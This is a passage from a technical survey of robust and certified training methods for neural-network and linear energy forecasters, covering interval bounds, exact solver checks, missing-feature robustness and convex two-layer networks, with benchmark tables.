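Developers can also reduce over-regularisation by introducing the bound gradually. Melis and colleagues train for one epoch with ε = 0, then raise ε over 20 to 120 epochs. Kaulen and colleagues found that giving the loss on clean data more weight for longer improved interval training.

### Combining a bound with an attack

The most successful recent methods mix certified training with gradient search. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

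(1 − κ) × loss on the attacked input + κ × interval loss bound,

where κ is between 0 and 1. If the search finds the worst case in the worked example, κ = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.502, compared with the exact 0.49. The mixture isn't a certified bound, so the developer has to verify the network after training. Another method, SABR, computes intervals only for a small region around the attacked input.

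De Palma adds a teacher, a network of the same design that has already undergone adversarial training, and trains the new network's hidden features to match the teacher's. Melis and colleagues also add such a teacher, but they train the new network's class probabilities on attacked images to match the teacher's probabilities on unaltered images.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, the share of images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change. Tiny ImageNet is a harder set of photographs. The first row comes from a benchmark that Melis and colleagues cite, and the last row gives results for MTL-IBP.

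| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5%, 56.0% | 48.5%, 35.3% | 26.8%, 19.8% |
| De Palma | 81.6%, 64.6% | 55.1%, 35.5% | 43.8%, 27.9% |
| Melis and colleagues | 79.2%, 65.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% | 40.1%, 28.2% |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9%, 64.5% | 54.2%, 35.3% | 39.8%, 30.7% |

The newer methods improve both measures for small changes. For changes of 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly improved, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled. They tuned their settings on the test images, which they describe as common practice. The results were worse when they used separate validation images for CIFAR-10, so small differences between the methods mean little.

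Certification still reduces clean accuracy. In the 2/255 setting, Melis and colleagues' teacher classified 88.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 79.2% for the certified network. But the verifier couldn't certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Gradient search had produced a network that was too hard to verify, though the teacher may well be robust on many of those images, since it withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4% of images.

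Melis and colleagues took about 7.4 hours on part of a graphics processor to train on CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, and about 73 hours to verify the result. With changes of 8/255, training took 4.4 hours and verification took 9.9. Kaulen and colleagues cut verification time by a factor of six to seven by reducing the limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds, and this did not change the outcome of their comparison of methods.

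### What carries over to forecasters

These accuracy figures are for image classifiers, so they don't show how much accuracy a load or wind forecaster would lose. Verifiers have been tested on networks closer to forecasting, such as those in the component-life and power-dispatch benchmarks described earlier, but those networks were already trained.

Tight bounds matter more for forecasters than for classifiers. A classifier is certified if the correct class provably keeps the highest score, so a loose bound does no harm as long as it proves that. With a forecaster, the bound itself is the result people use. If a grid operator plans reserves around a worst-case error of 1.3 GW when the true figure is 0.7 GW, it pays for an extra 0.6 GW of reserves.

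An error of ε = 0.1 on scaled weather features is about 13 times as large as a pixel change of 2/255, but Xu and Teng's forecaster has only 12 inputs, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. With fewer inputs, fewer errors add up in the first layer, and three small hidden layers give the bounds less room to loosen further. Training a load forecaster on interval bounds would take so little time that a developer could measure the loss of accuracy directly.

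### Making units stable

A developer can also train the network so that an exact solver can check it quickly. Xiao and colleagues add a penalty for unstable units, which need 0-1 variables. For a unit with limits l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative for an unstable unit and positive for a stable one. A unit with limits of −1 and 3 has a penalty of 0.96, and one with limits of 1 and 3 has a penalty of −1.00. The hyperbolic tangent makes the penalty smooth, so training can follow its gradient. Interval propagation computes the limits. It may classify some stable units as unstable, and so penalise them, but it never misses an unstable one.

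They tested the penalty on digit classifiers, allowing each pixel to change by up to a tenth of its range. Each row of the table adds one measure to those above it.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Proven robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| Removal of very small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
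| Removal of ReLUs that rarely change state | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Penalty on unstable units | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each, while the others cover 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes each. Despite this difference, most of the improvement clearly came from the simple penalty on weights. Adding the stability penalty then made solving 13 times faster. Across three sizes of pixel change, it made solving 4 to 13 times faster and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

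These times exclude preparing each program, which took another 4 to 10 seconds per image and included calculating its limits. If preparation took equally long with and without the penalty, the 13-fold speed-up would shrink to about 1.6 to 2.3 times overall. This matters more when training with an exact adversary than when checking a finished network, because the limits have to be recalculated after every weight update.

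The penalty was less successful on CIFAR-10, where solving was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. With changes of 8/255, the share of images proven robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The share that withstood a gradient attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%, so although the network became easier to verify, it probably did not become more robust.

### One exact check after training

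The practical alternative to training against an exact adversary is to train with a faster method and use the solver only on the finished forecaster. Xu and colleagues did this on a small scale, checking 15 examples after gradient-based training on scheduling costs. Tjeng and colleagues describe using the solver to decide the cases where an attack finds no harmful change but a bound can't rule one out. For one digit classifier, their exact check found a harmful change for 4.38% of images and proved all the others robust.

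Melis and colleagues arrange their verification so that the slowest method runs last. A forecaster with a maximum acceptable loss could use the same order for each test example:

1. Run a gradient or greedy search. If it finds a loss above the maximum, the example fails.
2. Compute the interval bound, then a linear bound if necessary. If either is below the maximum, the example passes.
3. Solve the mixed-integer programs only if the example is still undecided.

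The linear bound of 0.64 is enough to show that the worked example stays within a maximum loss of 0.7. If the maximum is 0.55, the example needs the solver, which proves that the worst case is 0.49.

If too many examples fail, the developer can retrain with more weight on the interval bound or the attacked inputs. The final check should use examples that were not used to choose these settings. Its guarantees apply only to those examples, but an interval bound is quick enough to compute for every new forecast.

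Even without the first two steps, checking the test examples takes far less solver time than training. At Xu and Teng's speeds, checking 6,400 examples would take about five minutes in sequence, or 20 seconds in parallel. If each program took a minute, the full check would take nine days on one machine and a random sample of 500 examples would take about 17 hours, while training with the same solver would take 18 years.

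## Forecasters whose robust training is tractable

Finding a ReLU network's exact worst case requires a mixed-integer program only because the network's forecast has bends, where its slope changes. A linear forecaster has none, so a formula or a sort is enough to find its exact worst case, and robust training becomes a linear program. Training a network with one hidden layer can be made convex, but the robust version allows very few bends near the training data.

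### Linear forecasters with bounded errors

Let the forecast be wᵀx + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. The error on correct inputs is r = y − wᵀx − b, and a perturbation δ changes it to r − wᵀδ. Since each entry of δ lies between −ε and ε, wᵀδ can take any value from −ε‖w‖₁ to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst perturbation pushes r further from zero, so the worst absolute error is

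|y − wᵀx − b| + ε‖w‖₁.

For example, suppose two weather features have weights of 0.8 and −0.3 GW, the error on correct inputs is 0.05 GW and ε = 0.1. The worst error is then 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.16 GW. If each feature has its own limit εⱼ, the second term becomes Σⱼ εⱼ|wⱼ|, and calendar features have a limit of zero.

The second term is the same for every example, so robust training with absolute errors is

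min over w and b of (1/n) Σᵢ |yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ − b| + ε‖w‖₁.

With the absolute loss, robust training of a linear forecaster is regression with a lasso penalty, which many developers already use to keep weights small. It can be solved as a linear program. The absolute value of each weight requires one extra variable and two inequalities, so protecting a model with 12 features against bounded errors adds only 12 variables and 24 constraints, even with 32,000 examples. With the squared loss, the worst case is (|r| + ε‖w‖₁)², which is no longer a simple penalty but is still convex in the weights, so a solver can find the best ones.

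### Missing features and duality

Losing feature j changes the error by eⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − cⱼ), where cⱼ is the replacement value. The largest increase in the error of one example is therefore

max Σⱼ αⱼeⱼ, with Σⱼ αⱼ ≤ γ and every αⱼ equal to 0 or 1.

Reversing the signs of the eⱼ gives the largest decrease.

The 0-1 restriction is unnecessary for a linear forecaster because the relaxation is exact. The relaxed linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, and every corner is a real pattern of missing features. A corner could have at most one fractional αⱼ, and only if the αⱼ summed to exactly γ, which is impossible because γ is a whole number and the other αⱼ are too.

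Training still has a maximisation inside a minimisation, which a linear programming solver can't handle directly. Duality replaces the inner maximum with an equal minimum:

min γλ + Σⱼ μⱼ, with λ + μⱼ ≥ eⱼ for every j, and λ and all μⱼ at least zero.

Here λ is an amount of harm counted once for each missing feature that the budget allows, and μⱼ covers any harm from feature j above λ. Any values of λ and μⱼ that meet the constraints give an upper limit on the harm, because each missing feature adds at most λ + μⱼ and at most γ features are missing. The lowest such limit equals the true maximum.

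In the earlier attack, blocking the three measurements raises the forecast by 60, 33 and 20 MW respectively. If any two may now be missing, however long they take to block, the worst total is 60 + 33 = 93 MW. Setting λ = 33 and μ = 27 for the first measurement gives the same total, 2 × 33 + 27 = 93.

Both minimisations can now go into a single program. Let s be 1 for errors in one direction and −1 for errors in the other. Robust training minimises (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ subject to

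- tᵢ ≥ s(yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ − b) + γλᵢₛ + Σⱼ μᵢₛⱼ
- λᵢₛ + μᵢₛⱼ ≥ s·wⱼ(xᵢⱼ − cⱼ)
- λᵢₛ ≥ 0 and μᵢₛⱼ ≥ 0

for every example i, every feature j that can go missing and both values of s. The recorded values and replacements are known, so every constraint is linear in the unknowns. The solver chooses the weights and the prices together and finds the best weights overall.

The uncertainty sets for bounded errors and missing features favour different weights. Suppose two thermometers always agree. Bounded errors can shift the forecast equally far whether one thermometer has all the weight or both share it equally, because ‖w‖₁ is the same. If one thermometer may go missing, sharing the weight halves the largest possible shift. Training against missing features therefore gives a direct reason to keep a backup sensor in use, while a lasso penalty does not.

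### Why the program grows with the data

All examples share one penalty when errors are bounded, but when features are missing, the harm depends on how far each recorded value is from its replacement. Losing the temperature, for example, matters more on a very cold day than on an average one. Each example therefore needs its own dual variables, with a separate set for each direction of forecast error. For 32,000 examples and six features that can go missing, the program has about 480,000 variables and 448,000 constraints, not counting the requirement that the dual variables be nonnegative. The wind experiment, with 14,900 examples and 24 measurements, would need about 760,000 variables.

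For this problem, Stratigakos, Andrianesis and colleagues (2022), in *Making Energy Forecasting Resilient to Missing Features*, propose a decomposition based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM splits a large problem into smaller ones and solves them repeatedly, bringing their answers closer to agreement. The paper describes the full program's size as polynomial in the numbers of observations and features, so it avoids the exponential growth in the number of missing-feature patterns.

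The forecaster can also be trained with gradient steps. For each example, the software sorts the shifts to find the exact worst pattern, then updates the weights as in the earlier training loop. One pass over 32,000 examples with 12 features takes a few million operations, or milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Because the worst-case loss is convex in the weights, gradient steps of suitably decreasing size approach the best value even if ties cause some steps to increase the loss. This guarantee does not extend to ReLU networks, even with an exact adversary.

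Finding the worst single missing pattern for the whole data set remains hard even for a linear forecaster, because it requires maximising the sum of absolute errors, which is a convex function of α. In that case, the linear program above gives only an upper bound.

### Tests on prices, load, wind and solar power

*Making Energy Forecasting Resilient to Missing Features* compares robust linear regression with models that use either regularisation, such as penalties on the weights, or randomisation, on electricity prices, load, wind production and solar production. The robust model's accuracy fell least overall when features were missing, and it also held up when the most important feature was deleted.

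The same paper extends the method to quantile regression, which estimates, for example, the level that demand has a 90% chance of staying below. For a quantile τ, the loss is τr when the forecast is too low and (1 − τ)|r| when it is too high. Adapting the program above only requires multiplying the right-hand side of the constraint on tᵢ by τ or 1 − τ. The method kept its advantage over the comparison models for these probabilistic forecasts.

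The later journal version, *Towards resilient energy forecasting*, develops three solution methods that all lead to linear programs but differ in how easy they are to solve and how conservative the resulting model is. In the same four applications, the robust models outperformed models that filled in missing values and performed about as well as models retrained without the missing features. Matching retraining is the stronger result, because retraining fits new weights to each set of remaining features, while robust regression accounts for missing features in advance.

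A single set of weights can still make forecasts too cautious when the budget is large, as in the later wind experiment by Stratigakos and Andrianesis.

### Convex training of two-layer networks

A network with one hidden layer can also be trained by convex optimisation. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) builds on a method by Pilanci and Ergen that fixes which training examples turn each hidden unit on. An activation pattern p records this for one unit, with dᵢₚ = 1 if the unit is on for example i and 0 if it is off.

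Suppose a unit has input weights u and output weight k. Once its pattern is fixed, its contribution to the forecast is

k·max(0, uᵀxᵢ) = dᵢₚ·(ku)ᵀxᵢ.

The product ku can be treated as a single unknown vector, which makes the contribution linear. The method works as follows:

1. List the patterns that some unit could produce on the training data.
2. For each pattern, create one weight vector vₚ⁺ for a positive output weight and another, vₚ⁻, for a negative one.
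3. Write the forecast for example i as Σₚ dᵢₚ·xᵢᵀ(vₚ⁺ − vₚ⁻).
4. Require (2dᵢₚ − 1)·xᵢᵀv ≥ 0 for each of these vectors and every example, so that each unit is on and off where its pattern specifies.
5. Minimise the loss plus a penalty on the size of the vectors, then convert the vectors back into ordinary network weights.

Most vectors can be zero in the solution, and a network with at most n + 1 hidden units can reach the optimum. Unlike the integer programs over weights described earlier, this program has no 0-1 variables, because the patterns are fixed before the solver starts.

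The first step is the difficult one. If temperature is the only feature, a unit switches on or off at a single temperature, so n different readings allow only 2n patterns. With 12 features and a constant, 32,000 examples allow up to about 5 × 10⁴⁵.

Bai and colleagues therefore draw random weight vectors, record the patterns they produce and solve the program with only those patterns. This no longer guarantees the best network, and the result depends on the random draw. Their theorem shows that, with enough sampled patterns, one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the training loss, but it doesn't limit how far the result is from the true optimum. The number of patterns required grows in proportion to the number of examples. With 32,000 examples and both of the theorem's probability levels set to 10%, it is about 640,000.

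In practice, they used far fewer patterns. On 40 random points with two features, adding patterns beyond 128 hardly reduced the training loss. For non-robust training on 11,809 images of the digits 2 and 8, they used 24 patterns, which allow up to 48 hidden units.

| Method | Training loss | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 422.4 | 98.86% | 74 s |
| Convex program, general solver | 1.1 | 70.99% | 14,879 s |
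| Convex program, 10 ADMM steps | 223.2 | 98.90% | 802 s |

The solver that came closest to the optimum produced by far the worst classifier, which Bai and colleagues attribute to overfitting. ADMM stopped early, which made it much faster and more accurate, but it still took about 11 times as long as gradient descent. On smaller, 196-pixel images of clothing, ADMM was faster than gradient descent, taking 11 seconds instead of 25. Load forecasters have even fewer inputs, which helps, but the number of constraints still grows with the data. With 24 patterns and 32,000 examples, the program has about 1.5 million pattern constraints for only 624 weights.

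### Robust constraints remove most bends

For robust training, the pattern has to stay correct when the inputs change. Bai and colleagues replace the fourth step with

(2dᵢₚ − 1)·xᵢᵀv ≥ ε‖v‖₁,

which prevents any unit from switching within the permitted error of a training example. The network is then linear around each example, so the earlier formula applies with the local slopes in place of the weights:

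worst absolute error = |rᵢ| + ε‖Σₚ dᵢₚ(vₚ⁺ − vₚ⁻)‖₁.

Here rᵢ is the error on the recorded inputs. With the squared loss, training remains a convex program, and the worst-case loss on each training example is exact. But the program excludes any network with an unstable unit at a training example, so its optimum is an upper bound on the lowest robust loss a two-layer network could achieve.

This exclusion severely limits forecasters trained on long records. In the earlier two-unit example, the heating unit switches at 17 °C. With ε = 3, the robust program would allow that unit only if no training reading were between 14 and 20 °C. A few years of hourly temperatures leave no such gap, so the program couldn't learn any bend within the range of the data and would return a straight line. More features make gaps possible in more directions, but 32,000 examples would still leave few gaps wide enough.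 Calendar features are an exception because they contain no errors. A unit could switch between months, for instance, and so give temperature different slopes in winter and summer.

The published tests are too small to show this problem. The regression test used eight training points with one feature, which leaves wide gaps between points where units can switch. In that test, robust training had a lower average test error than ordinary convex training for every ε from 0.1 to 0.9, with the best result near 0.3.

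The larger robust test used 600 images of birds and ships, reduced to 147 values each, and 36 patterns. Convex robust training was more accurate on both clean and attacked images than adversarial training with gradient search. It was also more accurate than training on the Wong–Kolter bound, which reached 74.05% on clean images and 58.65% under attack. With 147 inputs and so few examples, units can switch between examples far more freely than they would in a load data set.

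Bai and colleagues also sample patterns from perturbed copies of the data. Patterns that never occur on the recorded data can't improve the robust network, because the stricter constraint also applies to the recorded inputs and forces the weights of those patterns to zero.

### Uncertainty over distributions

Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, also fix activation patterns in advance, but they protect against changes in the data as a whole. The Wasserstein distance between two data sets is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one into the other. Their uncertainty set contains every probability distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance R of the training data, and they train the network to minimise the worst average loss over that set.

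A Wasserstein bound limits the average movement across all examples, whereas a bound on each input limits every example separately. With 1,000 examples and R = 0.01, every example could move by 0.01, or one could move by 10 while the rest stay fixed. The recorded targets can move too. A Wasserstein bound is better suited to training data with a few badly corrupted records than to data from a sensor with a known accuracy.

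For a linear forecaster with absolute errors, the two approaches can lead to the same training problem. If distance is the largest change in any feature and the targets stay fixed, the worst average error is the ordinary average plus R‖w‖₁, the same as for bounded errors with ε = R. Because the absolute error grows at a constant rate, moving one example far raises the average error no more than spreading the same total movement over many examples.

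To apply this idea to a network, Pallage and Lesage-Landry expand each example into one copy of its features per pattern and set the copy to zero where the pattern is off. With three patterns that are on, off and on, x becomes (x, 0, x). The network is then a linear regression on these expanded features, with the same pattern constraints as before. If distance is the sum of absolute changes, training minimises

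(1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + R·max over k of |βₖ|,

where β contains all the weights on the expanded features and a −1 for the target. This is a linear program. With Euclidean distance, the Euclidean size of β replaces the largest entry, and the program remains convex.

The reformulation is exact for changes to the expanded features, but these don't always match changes to real inputs. It lets two copies of the same temperature move independently, although a real temperature has only one value. It can also miss real changes, because a tiny change in temperature can switch a pattern on and make a whole copy jump from zero to x, which may be further than R allows. The method therefore doesn't certify a forecaster against sensor errors of up to ε.

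Pallage and Lesage-Landry check stability separately, with a mixed-integer program that finds the largest change in output that a small input change can cause anywhere in the input range. On a data set about the energy efficiency of buildings, this largest change reached the millions for weakly regularised networks, partly because of how the researchers rescaled the output. Larger values of R generally made the networks more stable, but networks with many hidden units and little regularisation had the lowest test errors. Convex training made the weights easier to choose, but checking the trained network still required 0-1 variables.

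### Forecasting the consumption of 16 buildings

In the main energy test, the models predict the hourly consumption of 16 non-residential buildings in Montréal. The eight inputs are four values that encode the day and hour, a flag for weekends and holidays, and the temperature, solar irradiance and wind speed. Each model trains on 12 weeks of data, about 2,000 examples, and predicts the next week. The comparison includes a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model), a linear model with the same Wasserstein protection, and linear support vector regression. Each model had 15 tuning runs.

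The robust network had a lower average absolute error than the Gaussian process on 10 of the 16 buildings, and their root-mean-square errors were similar. The linear models were less accurate in most cases. Support vector regression did worst and was consistently less accurate than the Wasserstein linear model.

With convex training, forecasts on the training data can also be constrained to be non-negative. This reduced negative forecasts in testing from 2,277 to 1,431 with no significant change in accuracy. The rest remained because the constraint doesn't apply to new inputs.

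These results are good evidence that a small convex network can forecast real consumption well, but weaker evidence that it is robust. The building test has no corrupted inputs and no comparison with the same network without Wasserstein protection. A separate test on synthetic data has both. When 40% of the training examples were outliers but none of the tuning data were, the Wasserstein network, a network with an ordinary weight penalty and a deep network performed similarly on three of four functions, and the Wasserstein network did best on the fourth. When the 40% of outliers were spread across both the training and tuning data, linear models became competitive. Much of the benefit may therefore come from regularisation in general.

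Pallage and Lesage-Landry found that free software could solve the program fairly quickly, but only with fewer than 300 hidden units and fewer than 3,000 examples. The method handles only one output and doesn't yet run on graphics processors. Their theoretical limit on the error for new data assumes that the examples are independent, but consecutive hours of consumption aren't.

### How much accuracy simpler models lose

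Whether a linear forecaster is accurate enough depends on the task. In the wind experiment, choosing the linear model to allow exact robust training would not have reduced accuracy at the two shortest horizons, but would have reduced it at the longer ones. Nonlinear models were also more accurate for the Montréal buildings.

A developer can recover some of this flexibility by choosing the bends in advance. The two-unit temperature forecaster is linear in two fixed features, max(0, 17 − t) and max(0, t − 20). If the temperature is missing, both features change by known amounts, so their combined effect can replace eⱼ in the linear program. For bounded errors, the worst reading is at one end of the range or at a bend inside it. At 18 °C with ε = 3, only 15, 17, 20 and 21 °C need checking. As long as the forecaster adds the effects of different weather measurements, a few linear constraints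 per measurement and example make the robust program exact, even with thousands of examples near the bends.

The developer gives up the network's ability to find its own bends and to learn how measurements interact, such as when wind increases demand on a cold day. Xu and Teng's experiment doesn't show how much that ability improves load forecasts, because it included no linear model. A linear model with fixed temperature bends, trained on the same missing-feature patterns, would be a quick and useful comparison.
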